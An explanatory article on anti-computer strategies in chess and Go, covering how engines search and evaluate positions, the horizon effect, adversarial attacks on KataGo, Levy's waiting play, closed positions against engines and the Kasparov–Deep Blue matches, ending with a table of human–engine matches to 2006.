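# Anti-computer strategies in chess and Go, and what became of the weaknesses they used

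## How chess and Go programs choose moves, and what counts as exploiting one

Anti-computer strategy means trying to beat a program at chess, Go or a similar game by exploiting errors it makes reliably, rather than by playing better overall. People began using it in the 1970s, when chess programs first became hard for strong players to beat, and refined it for as long as the best humans still had a chance. Humans no longer have a chance in ordinary play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, in 2016. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading chess program, now rates it above any human even on old hardware. But programs kept making reliable errors, at least in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that human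 experts can use, without a computer's help, to beat programs far stronger than any professional.

How such an error comes about depends on how the engine, as players call a program that chooses moves, does its work.

### Look-ahead and evaluation in chess

A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies. It cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops partway and uses an evaluation function to score the position it has reached. Programmers measure the depth of the search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

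In an example tree two plies deep, White can make a quiet move or a capture, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White: +1 and +3 after the quiet move, −2 and +9 after the capture. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the quiet move is worth +1 and the capture −2, and White plays the quiet move. The +9 is irrelevant because Black would have to choose the reply that leads to it. This procedure, taking the maximum where White chooses and the minimum where Black does, is called minimax.

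Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as plain minimax while scoring fewer positions. Once the search has found that the quiet move is worth +1 and that one reply to the capture yields −2, it can drop the capture, because the other reply could only make the capture worse for White or leave it at −2. It never scores the +9 position. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) compared the two methods on a position with a checkmate available. Searching three plies deep, minimax visited 46,828 positions and alpha-beta visited 9,050.

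These cuts are safe because a skipped line could not have changed the choice of move. Practical engines also make less safe cuts. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that passing would always be worse than making the best move, which is false in some endgames. But most of the weaknesses an opponent can target are in the scores and in the point at which the search stops.

For the scores, the Stockfish that won the main engine championship in 2016 is a fair specimen of the older design. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its evaluation as a weighted sum:

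score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a hand-written feature, such as material, pawn structure, king safety or trapped pieces, and each w is a weight that the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum can include only knowledge that somebody could put into words. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with one of Shredder's bad positional moves, hoping to program a fix, but the player told him only that one doesn't play like that.

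Suppose the search stops just after a queen takes a defended knight. The evaluation function counts the extra knight and scores the position as good, although the opponent is about to take the queen. Engines therefore run a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet before scoring it. This corrects errors from exchanges of pieces, but not errors from slower events beyond the search depth, which are called the horizon effect.

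A richer evaluation function takes longer to compute, which leaves less time for searching. Klein cites the engine Fruit, which beat many rivals with a rather simple evaluation because it could search deeper. Top engines have since stopped using hand-written features. Stockfish dropped them altogether in version 16.1 and now scores positions with a small neural network, still within an alpha-beta search.

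An engine can play roughly the first ten moves of a game without calculating, by taking them from a stored collection called an opening book. At the second World Computer Chess Championship, in 1977, 14 of the 16 programs had one. A book saves time and supplies human knowledge where calculation is least useful, but the engine has to start calculating as soon as the opponent plays a move that is not in the book. Dark Horse, one of the two programs without a book that year, beat a program called Chaos partly by playing an unusual opening move.

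### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Black starts, and either player may pass. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones never move, but a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. A group with two separate eyes is alive. The opponent can never capture it, because a stone played in one eye would have no liberties and the group would still have the other eye as a liberty. A group with only one eye dies if the opponent fills its outside liberties and then plays in the eye. Some points look like eyes but are not, because the opponent can play there to capture part of the surrounding wall.

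The aim is territory, the empty points that a player's living stones surround. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the rules that researchers use for engines, the board is counted as it stands, and this difference has decided the outcome of some experiments. White receives a few points, called komi, for moving second. When the players are of unequal strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones, called handicap stones.

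Alpha-beta search works badly in Go. Klein quotes estimates of about 35 possible moves in an average chess position and about 250 in Go, so searching four plies ahead without pruning means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go also lacks a quick evaluation function. Counting material is a rough guide in chess, but a large group in Go may be worth nothing because the opponent will capture it forty moves later.

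### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programmers turned instead to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which concentrates its search on moves that have looked promising so far. In its original form, the engine judged a position by playing random games from it to the end and counting the wins. This method needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but it has a characteristic weakness, which Klein illustrates. If nearly every reply to a move loses and only one saves the game for the opponent, random play will mostly miss that reply, and the move will look better than it is.

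AlphaGo and its successors replace most of this guesswork with neural networks. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. In AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, a single network does both jobs and the search no longer plays random games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search that repeats one cycle many times. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update an average for every move on the path. Each pass is called a visit, and the number of visits measures how much the program has searched.

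At each step down the tree the engine takes the move with the highest value of the following expression, known as the PUCT rule:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average of all evaluations found so far below move a, from the viewpoint of the player choosing.
- P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives to move a.
- N is the number of visits that have gone through the moves available in this position, taken together.
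- n(a) is the number of those that went through move a.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Early on, the second term dominates and the search follows the policy network. As n(a) grows, that term shrinks and the average Q dominates instead. When time is up, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits, according to the *Alphazero Primer* from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine built on the same method.

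This can go wrong when a move starts with a very low probability. Suppose there are two moves, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and c is 1. The favoured move keeps returning an average of 0.5, and the unvisited move counts as 0, the convention that the Lc0 project attributes to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go. The search then first visits the neglected move after about 2,700 visits to its rival. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits to choose each move. Its designers knew of the problem and added random noise to the probabilities during training so that the search might try every move, but they did this only for the move about to be played, not for replies deeper in the tree.

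The method is nonetheless strong because it is selective. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games in a match against the Stockfish of the time, though it examined only about 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### Self-play

The networks learn from games that the engine plays against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random settings and so with random moves. In each position of each game it ran a tree search, and the visit counts gave a set of move probabilities, π, that was usually better than the network's own first guess, p. The game's result, z, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity small:

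(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the network's estimate v towards the actual result. The sum, over all moves a, pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games, which produces better training data. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

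Self-play can leave exploitable errors, even though an engine that repeatedly plays itself should learn to correct its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real training run is finite, and the network learns only from positions that arise when two copies of the same engine play each other. If neither copy plays towards a certain kind of position, the data will contain almost no examples of it.

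Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found an error of this sort in a Go program they had trained by AlphaZero's method. They trained a second program only to beat it. The second program kept playing until the board was nearly full, and the Go program then passed, even though it would lose the final count. The Go program had given passing such a low probability that its search barely explored it, and it evaluated the resulting position as a certain win. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but the pass had already received so many visits that the program played it anyway. The weakness is partly an artefact of scoring, because human opponents would have removed the dead stones and conceded the game. Timbers and colleagues guess that the program had encountered boards like this only at the very start of its training and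 had since forgotten how to evaluate them.

### Measuring exploitability

Game theory has a measure for how much a fixed way of playing gives away. Write π now for a player's whole strategy and b(π) for the best possible reply to it, by an opponent who knows it completely. The player's exploitability is

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is what the player would get if both sides played perfectly, and v(π, b(π)) is what the player gets against that best reply. Timbers and colleagues average this quantity over both players; for a symmetric game with the same strategy on each side the result is the same.

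Rock-paper-scissors makes a small example. Count a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that v* is 0. The player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent has three simple replies:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +¼ |
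| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −¼ |

Paper is the best reply and earns a quarter of a point per round. The player averages −¼ against it, so the exploitability is 0 − (−¼) = ¼. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1.

An opponent who picks all three moves equally often, which is perfect play in this game, averages (0 + ¼ − ¼)/3, or zero, against the biased player. An opponent who always plays paper, a terrible strategy in general, averages ¼ per round. A weakness of this kind can therefore go unexposed through years of play against sound opponents.

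The formula is less directly useful in chess and Go. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the best reply. The result would also be too coarse a measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since the best opponent beats both every time. Researchers therefore train an opponent, called the adversary, against the engine, called the victim, and report how often the adversary wins and how much computing this took. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

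Failing to find an exploit proves much less than finding one. When Timbers and colleagues tried their method on a chess program, the adversary beat an early version but never won a game against later ones, so it had no wins to learn from. Yet the program was weak enough that the stronger settings of Stockfish beat it easily.

### Strength, handicaps and exploits

An exploit is a repeatable way to beat an engine through an error it makes reliably, without being the stronger player overall. A win is not an exploit if the winner is simply stronger, as Stockfish is stronger than the engines of the 1990s. Nor is it an exploit if it depends on a handicap, such as extra stones in Go or the engine starting without a piece in chess. Such a win shows that the gap in strength is smaller than the handicap. A single lucky win doesn't count either, nor does training a better engine of the ordinary kind,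 even if the training took little computing.

The clearest sign of an exploit is non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Wang and colleagues used this as their test. Their adversaries beat KataGo, the strongest Go engine then publicly available, and KataGo beats human professionals. Yet most amateurs beat the adversaries, so the adversaries were not beating KataGo by playing Go well.

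Before that result, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, had proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but they expected long cycles to occur mostly in weak and middling play and to become rarer towards the top, where skill would decide nearly every game. KataGo is close to the top and still belongs to a cycle. The two findings are compatible if most opponents one would normally sample can be ranked by skill, and the exception is a strategy so odd that nobody samples it without looking for it.

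The test is harder to apply to human players. A grandmaster who steers a chess engine into positions it evaluates badly will also beat nearly everyone else, so no cycle appears. The evidence has to come from the games instead: whether the wins cluster in one type of position, whether other players can repeat them, and how the same player does against the engine when playing normally.

When an exploit stops working, the engine may have lost the error, or the error may have moved to positions no one has checked, which makes the history hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they repaired KataGo. Their first adversary won by luring it into passing too soon, so they added a rule that forbade it to pass while it still had any legal move, even a bad one, outside its own secure territory. This stopped the original attack. But Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever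 plays first loses stones and the right move is to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the repaired one has to play, loses its stones and loses the game by 25.5 points. A new adversary learned to set up these standoffs against the repaired KataGo, though it lost to the original. Rerunning the old attack would have suggested that the repair was a complete success, because the new weakness was only found by training an adversary against the repaired engine.

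## The horizon effect and waiting play, 1973 to 1989

Chess programs barely improved between 1968 and 1973. The best searched about five plies deep and still played below the level of the median tournament player. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion working at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the search method itself was at fault. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) called the method's most serious flaw the horizon effect. When a program can delay an unavoidable loss beyond the depth it searches, the loss disappears from its score, so it will give up material to play the delaying moves.

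### The doomed bishop

Berliner's standard example appears in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4 (players name squares by file, a to h, and rank, 1 to 8). If the bishop retreats to b3, Black attacks it again by pushing a second pawn from c5 to c4, and the bishop has no safe square. White can also advance a pawn from e4 to attack a black knight on f6, but this does not save the bishop.

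Suppose the program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search that considers only captures. Count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3¼ and a rook as 5. Three lines matter:

| White | Black | White | Material for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop retreats to b3 | Pawn to c4 | Bishop takes the c4 pawn | 1 − 3¼ = −2¼, once Black recaptures |
| Pawn to e5 | Pawn takes bishop | Pawn takes knight | −3¼ + 3¼ = 0 |
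| Pawn to e5 | Pawn takes the e5 pawn | Bishop retreats to b3 | −1 |

In the first line White appears to be a pawn up after three plies, but the quiescence search finds the recapture and corrects the score to −2¼. If White pushes the e-pawn instead, Black has two serious replies. Taking the bishop costs Black the knight, so minimax selects the other reply, taking the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, and the three-ply search ends just before Black's decisive push to c4. The quiescence search also skips the push because it is not a capture, which leaves the score at −1. The program gives up the pawn because −1 is better for White than −2¼.

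On the next turn the bishop is still doomed. This time the search finds that White can take a black bishop with a rook, let the knight recapture, and then retreat its own bishop. This loses 5 − 3¼ = 1¾ points, again less than 2¼, so the program plays it. White then loses the bishop anyway. In total it has lost 1 + 1¾ + 2¼ = 5 points of material, when it could have lost only 2¼ by giving up the bishop at once. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, until they had gone from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

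He also described a reverse form, the positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a benefit too early because the better version lies beyond its search depth. In one of his endgames, White can advance a pawn at once and trade it for a knight, or first drive the knight away with two quiet bishop moves and then promote the pawn to a queen without losing anything. A three-ply search finds only the first plan.

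### Repairs, and why a horizon remains

Quiescence search was introduced to correct errors in exchanges of pieces, but it considers only captures, while the main search considers every kind of move. In the bishop example, the delaying moves postpone the push to c4 until the quiescence search, which ignores it because it isn't a capture.

Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, at MIT, and Northwestern University's Chess series therefore searched any new best line two plies further before accepting it. In the example, the longer search includes the push to c4, so the program does not advance its e-pawn. However, the extension catches only threats that take one move to carry out. Berliner remarked that hardly anyone noticed this limit, because programs of that standard rarely had to deal with longer threats.

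Programmers also added extensions for particular kinds of move. A check is the easiest way to delay a loss, since the opponent has to answer it. Hyatt (2006) gives the example of a trapped queen in *Re: What is horizon effect?*. A program that keeps giving check until the search runs out of depth never reaches the capture, and scores the queen as saved. Searching a ply deeper after every check recovers some of the depth that the check used up. Captures delay a loss in the same way, because the opponent usually has to recapture. Mac Hack typically looked six plies ahead, but went further wherever pieces were still under attack at the end of the search. According to a recollection in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, this meant comparing scores taken at different depths, which caused other problems.

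The simplest fix is to search deeper everywhere. With five plies, the program in Berliner's example could hide the loss of the bishop only by giving up both the pawn and the rook for a bishop. That would lose 2¾ points, more than the 2¼ it is trying to save, so it would let the bishop go. In general, a program delays a loss only if the moves that hide it give up less material than the loss itself. Each delaying move and its reply use up two plies, so a program that searches deeper has to give up more to hide a loss, and it makes this mistake less often.

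Deeper search does not eliminate the horizon effect, because some losses are large and some delays give up little material. The wiki reproduces a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along the board's longest diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns in turn, and the bishop takes each one. After eight plies the queen is still on the board, so a simple program counts it as saved in exchange for four pawns. Delays that lose no material, such as harmless checks, can push a loss beyond any fixed search depth if there are enough of them. In Go, a ladder can run across the whole board, so its outcome can be dozens of plies away.

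Nobody could remove the horizon effect entirely, and programmers disagreed about how to deal with it. Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, said in 1998 that the remedy was to get faster. Amir Ban, who co-wrote the program Junior, replied that horizon errors limited a program's strength more than search depth did, and that searching every line deeper was a poor way to reduce them. Berliner had wanted to do away with the division between the two kinds of search. His program, CAPS-II, followed a few relevant lines as far as ten plies and solved tactical problems well, but it did not play a good complete game. Fast programs did better in competition. In the 1980 world championship play-off, Ken Thompson's deep-searching Belle beat the more knowledgeable Chaos. Tony Marsland, in the book that Thompson (1990) prefaced, calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that depth more than made up for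 missing knowledge.

### Setting the trap on purpose

A player can also provoke a horizon error. Frederic Friedel, a German science journalist who later co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, described several ways to do this in magazine articles in 1983. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) is his translation of the first article. In one position, Black is bound to lose a rook but wins easily by letting it go. Many programs of the time let White's bishop take four pawns, one after another, to delay losing the rook, and ended up with a draw.

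Another position needed some cunning from the human. A black knight stands on h1, where the white king on g2 can take it. Taking it loses, because Black's king then moves in to support its pawns. Playing the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, on its third level, Friedel moved his king away to f3. The knight was still lost, since the king could come back for it, but the capture was now far enough off that the machine could delay it beyond the end of its search by giving up a pawn. The machine's next move was good, but it was chosen because it would attack White's bishop and so gain time. Then the machine gave up a second pawn, and the game was a draw. Had the king stayed on g2, the search would have shown the knight lost in every line, and the machine would have won because it would not have tried to save it.

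This was an exploit in the strict sense. White had a lost position and did not need to outplay the machine, only to put the loss the right number of moves away. Anyone with the same model on the same setting could repeat it.

Programmers responded by making their programs search suspicious lines a few plies further, and particular traps stopped working. They did not always disclose what they had changed, so Friedel composed positions to find out (Friedel, 2020, *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*). In one, Black can win by marching the king up the board and pushing a pawn. Several programs instead gave up five pawns in succession to delay a white pawn's promotion to a queen, and lost.

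Such a test can mislead. Friedel gave a leading table-top computer a 1922 study by Leonid Kubbel in which White wins by sacrificing a knight, with checkmate eleven plies away. After an hour and a half, the machine chose the sacrifice. A reader, Timm Deeg, then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the machine had not found the mate. It had chosen the sacrifice because this pushed a black pawn's promotion past the machine's search horizon. When Friedel let it calculate all night, it went back to a losing move.

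These tricks no longer work. In 2020 Friedel wanted readers to experience the rook position as it had been in 1983, but the engine on his website won it even with a thousandth of a second per move.

### Levy's waiting game

Friedel's tricks needed a special position, but David Levy found an approach he could use from the first move. It exploited programs' lack of any long-term plan, another weakness Berliner had pointed out. In Berliner's illustration, a program playing White in an endgame moves its king to the most central square, where its evaluation function gives the highest score. White could win by walking the king around the side of the board, but this takes too many moves for a five-ply search to find. Because the program must move on its next turn, it shifts the king to a slightly worse square. If the opponent creates no threats, the program keeps making moves like this.

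Levy was Scottish champion in 1968 when he met John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, at a party in Edinburgh. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls that he beat McCarthy at chess and McCarthy replied that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. Donald Michie, the host, took half of the bet. Michie later doubled his share, and Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki joined in, bringing the total to £1,250.

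The deciding match took place in Toronto in August 1978. Levy, by then an International Master, the title below grandmaster, played Chess 4.7, the latest version of the Northwestern program, which ran on a Cyber 176 mainframe in Minneapolis. He checked every move for tactical tricks up to about seven moves long and otherwise made moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He says the program occasionally created a small weakness or moved a piece away from the area where he meant to attack.

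Levy took waiting play too far in the first game. He spent the opening on small pawn moves and retreats, Chess 4.7 gave up a knight to break open his king's position, and he nearly lost before escaping with a draw. He won the second and third games. In the fourth he deliberately tried sharp play with an unsound opening, the Latvian Gambit, and lost. He returned to waiting play in the fifth and won, which settled the six-game match at 3½–1½.

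The third game, whose moves are in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, illustrates the method. Levy, playing White, opened by moving his c-pawn two squares, then moved his a-, d- and g-pawns one square each. Chess 4.7 soon exchanged knights in a way that opened the b-file for White's rooks, and later pushed its own b-pawn to a square where they could attack it. It moved its pieces back and forth without a clear purpose. Its queen went from d6 to c5 and back, and one of its rooks went from a8 to d8, b8, d8 again and, by move 32, back to a8. Levy had meanwhile exchanged queens and lined up both rooks on the b-file. He then got a pawn through on the c-file that no black pawn could stop. It reached the seventh rank on move 38, and he won four moves later.

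The match score alone is weak evidence that waiting was an exploit. Levy put himself at least 200 rating points above the program. The standard rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

or 3.8 points from five games, slightly more than he actually scored. The contrast between the games is better evidence, since the same player lost when he played sharply and won two games with the same quiet opening. Even there the comparison rests on a single loss, with an opening he knew to be bad.

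Levy made a second bet, of $1,000 over five years, and in 1984 played Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion. He had trained with another International Master, Danny Kopec, and developed what he now called the "do-nothing" strategy. He remembers winning 4–0, perhaps with one game forfeited because of a hardware fault. He and the magazine *Omni* then offered a $5,000 prize, $1,000 of it from Levy, to the first team whose program could beat him in a match.

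### Deep Thought

By early 1989 the likely winner was Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon around a special-purpose chip. Michie still gave Levy's approach a chance. In *Computer slayer*, Keene (1989) quotes him on the style, which Levy summed up as "do nothing — but do it very well", and on an informal test of it. Dominic Lawson, a former county player, had an hour or so of coaching from Levy and then played Deep Thought in a 30-minute game. According to Michie, Lawson drew such poor positional play from the machine that it was in extreme jeopardy, but he ran short of time and lost. This single fast game is the only sign from the period that someone other than Levy could use the method.

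Levy played his own match in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. He had predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did.

The main change was speed. The Spectator (1989) reported that Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions per second and looked about ten moves ahead. The Northwestern program had managed about 2,600 positions per second on its Cyber 176. With 35 possible moves in an average position, alpha-beta search at its most efficient has to score roughly 35^(d/2) positions to look d plies ahead. For ten plies that is 35⁵, or about 53 million, which Deep Thought could score in 75 seconds and the Northwestern program in five and a half hours. The ten moves in the report must have been plies, since twenty plies would have taken Deep Thought over a century. By the same formula, the extra speed added about three plies. Deep Thought might therefore detect a plan in time to stop it where Chess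 4.7 would have detected it too late, and Levy had to avoid tactical tricks that were about three plies longer.

Besides the difference in speed, Levy had played no serious chess for more than ten years, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* blames the result partly on his blunders. The Deep Thought team had also added 30 new terms to the evaluation function before the match. Levy did not play a waiting game in the third game, where he gave up a bishop for two pawns in the first eleven moves and lost in 22. He recalls having a very good position in the first game but says the program could see too much for him to keep it. The match therefore showed that waiting could no longer save a weaker player, but left open whether it could help a stronger one, such as Kasparov, who tried it against Deep Blue.

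## Closed positions against grandmaster-strength chess programs, 1989 to 2008

Kasparov played Deep Thought in October 1989, two months before Levy did, and won both games. He was still far stronger than any engine, so he needed no special method. The gap closed during the 1990s. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, writes in the foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) that humans and engines were close in strength for perhaps ten to fifteen years, and that by about 2010 humans had no chance. While the two sides were close, players tried to lock the pawns so that the engine had little to calculate. Some also made odd opening moves to take the engine out of its opening book.

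### Why locked pawns hurt engines

A pawn moves straight ahead but captures diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. When several pairs do this in the centre, the position is closed. Rooks and bishops have few open lines, and there is little to capture. Players manoeuvre behind their pawns and wait for a good moment to play a pawn break, an advance that attacks the opposing pawns and opens the position.

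Engines won most of their games by finding captures and checks that punished a mistake, and a closed position offers few of either. The important plans also take many moves. Suppose Black plans to move a knight out of the f-pawn's way, support the pawn's advance with another pawn, push it, exchange pawns and bring a rook to the open file. With White's replies, this might take fifteen plies. Moving the knight and loosening the pawns near the king immediately lower Black's evaluation by, say, 0.3 of a pawn, and the attack gains a whole pawn only at the end. A twelve-ply search includes the loss but not the gain, so the engine rejects the plan.

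The engine still has to move, and small terms in its evaluation function then decide which move it plays, as in Berliner's example of the king in the centre. It therefore often moves a piece to gain a few hundredths of a pawn and moves it back soon afterwards.

Darryl Johansen, an Australian master, used a closed position to beat Deep Thought in an exhibition game in Sydney in 1991. He pushed a pawn to d5 on move 7, although his pieces were not well placed to support it, because he knew that engines handled closed positions badly. Deep Thought, playing Black, had only one active plan, which was to push the f-pawn. Instead it moved a knight from f6 to g8 and straight back, then shifted a rook and a bishop to no purpose, while Johansen broke through on the other side of the board and won in 37 moves. A programmer could reward the f-pawn advance in this particular pawn structure, so Müller and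 Schaeffer go too far when they write that nobody could teach the idea to a calculating machine. But there are a great many pawn structures, and each would need its own rule.

The evaluation function also overvalued pieces that pawns had shut in. In 1993 the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen played four games in Copenhagen against a prototype of Deep Blue. In the first he exchanged its knights and left it with two bishops, which are strong in open positions, but he kept the position closed. He won that game and drew the other three. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, said Larsen's strategy should not have worked if the machine had been programmed to exchange pawns and open lines for its bishops.

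### Results over many games

The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, give a larger sample than any match. Equal numbers of humans and engines took part, and every game paired a human with an engine. At first the humans were local players led by a few International Masters, and some of the locals prided themselves on beating computers by special methods. In 1988, 16 humans beat 16 engines by 53 points to 43. The engines first won in 1993, by 98½ to 93½, although strong grandmasters had joined the human side by then. The 1994 event ended level at 114 points each, and the engines won the last three tournaments.

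Müller and Schaeffer caution that the line-ups changed too much from year to year for the scores to measure progress. They find the Harvard Cup easier to interpret because its human players were all grandmasters. Each player had 25 minutes per game. The grandmasters won 13½–2½ in 1989 and 23½–12½ in 1995, so their share of the points fell from 84 to 65 percent. The engines improved more than these figures suggest, because the 1989 field included Deep Thought and other special machines, while the later fields were mostly programs for ordinary microcomputers.

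Neither series separated anti-computer play from ordinary good play, and the evidence from individual games is mixed. At Aegon in 1995, John van der Wiel beat the engine Hiarcs exactly as recommended. Playing Black, he let the centre lock by move 4 and then moved his bishop back to its starting square. Hiarcs advanced pawns on both sides of the board and took a pawn with a bishop. Van der Wiel lined up both rooks against the bishop and won in 35 moves. At the same event, Susan Polgar followed other common advice by exchanging pieces and waiting for the engine to misplay the endgame, but MChess Pro played it well and beat her.

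David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, had the most striking Aegon results. He scored 11½ points out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 events combined, when he was nearly 70. Bronstein accepted that closed positions were the standard remedy but preferred complicated ones. He gave up a pawn or so, expecting the engine to overrate its extra material and play too boldly, and then attacked its king. In a 1993 game, the engine Hitech took a pawn with a rook that then became trapped. Material was level by the usual count, with the trapped rook still worth its full five points, but Bronstein soon won. Like Larsen, he exploited the engines' fixed material values, but he did so without keeping the position quiet.

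### Leaving the opening book

Playing an unusual move to take an engine out of its opening book, as Dark Horse had done to Chaos in 1977, is a separate tactic from closing the position, and the two can work against each other. Opening moves are often rare because they are weak, and the human who plays one also gives up his own opening knowledge.

Bronstein may have been trying an odd opening as an anti-computer strategy when he lost to Hitech at the 1990 Aegon tournament. By move 16, six of his last nine moves had been with the queen. Hitech attacked with its better-developed pieces and won in 24 moves. In the 1994 Harvard Cup, Alexander Shabalov opened with the Center Game, an old line in which White brings the queen out on the third move. His opponent, the engine WChess, later gave up a pawn for an attack and won in 40 moves. In both games the odd opening led to open, tactical play, where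 engines were strongest.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

IBM built Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, to beat the world champion. Kasparov played a six-game match against it in February 1996 and lost the first game. No reigning champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed before. He then won two games and drew two, so he led 3–2 before the last.

In that game Kasparov had White and locked up the queenside. By move 30 he had pawns on a5, b6 and c5. Deep Blue had a rook on a8 and a bishop on b8, and neither piece had a safe move for the rest of the game. By Berliner's count, 8¼ points of material took no part in play. Kasparov could attack with more pieces than Deep Blue could use to defend, and IBM's team resigned after his 43rd move. He won the match 4–2.

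For the return match in May 1997, IBM hired Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who had won 14, drawn five and lost none of his Harvard Cup games against engines before the 1995 event. Deep Blue now examined about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov chose openings meant to avoid its opening book. In the third game he began by moving his d-pawn one square, which is almost never seen in top-level play, and the game ended in a draw.

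Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Kasparov scored two points from his three games with White, where he opened quietly or oddly, and half a point from his three games with Black. Both his losses came in well-known openings. Because playing White is itself an advantage, six games can't show whether the odd openings helped or hurt him, though critics have often blamed them for his defeat.

The second game is the best evidence against relying on closed positions. Kasparov thought passive play was too dangerous with Black, so he chose a closed form of a known opening, the Ruy Lopez, where he expected Deep Blue to have trouble finding a plan. Deep Blue gained space, kept control and won, although analysts soon found that Kasparov could probably have drawn the final position. In the sixth game he allowed a knight sacrifice that Deep Blue had in its opening book, and lost in 19 moves.

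Kasparov later wrote of the match: "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess." He was an attacking player who knew a great deal of opening theory, and the anti-computer openings he chose against Deep Blue gave him little chance to use either strength.

Kramnik thinks Kasparov was still a stronger player than Deep Blue when they met in 1997. While preparing for his own match with Deep Fritz, he went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement, although it examined far fewer positions. Developers had therefore improved their evaluation functions, and engines no longer needed special hardware to reach Deep Blue's level.

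### Matches against commercial engines, 1998 to 2006

Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost an eight-game match to the engine Rebel by 5–3 in 1998. He scored only 1½ points in the six blitz and rapid games, but 1½ points in the two games at tournament speed. Engines had a clear advantage in fast games and a much smaller one, if any, in long games.

The main matches of the period, all at long time controls, went as follows.

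| Year | Match | Score | Human wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 4–2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1997 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2003 | Kasparov–Deep Junior | 3–3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2003 | Kasparov–X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2005 | Adams–Hydra | ½–5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2006 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

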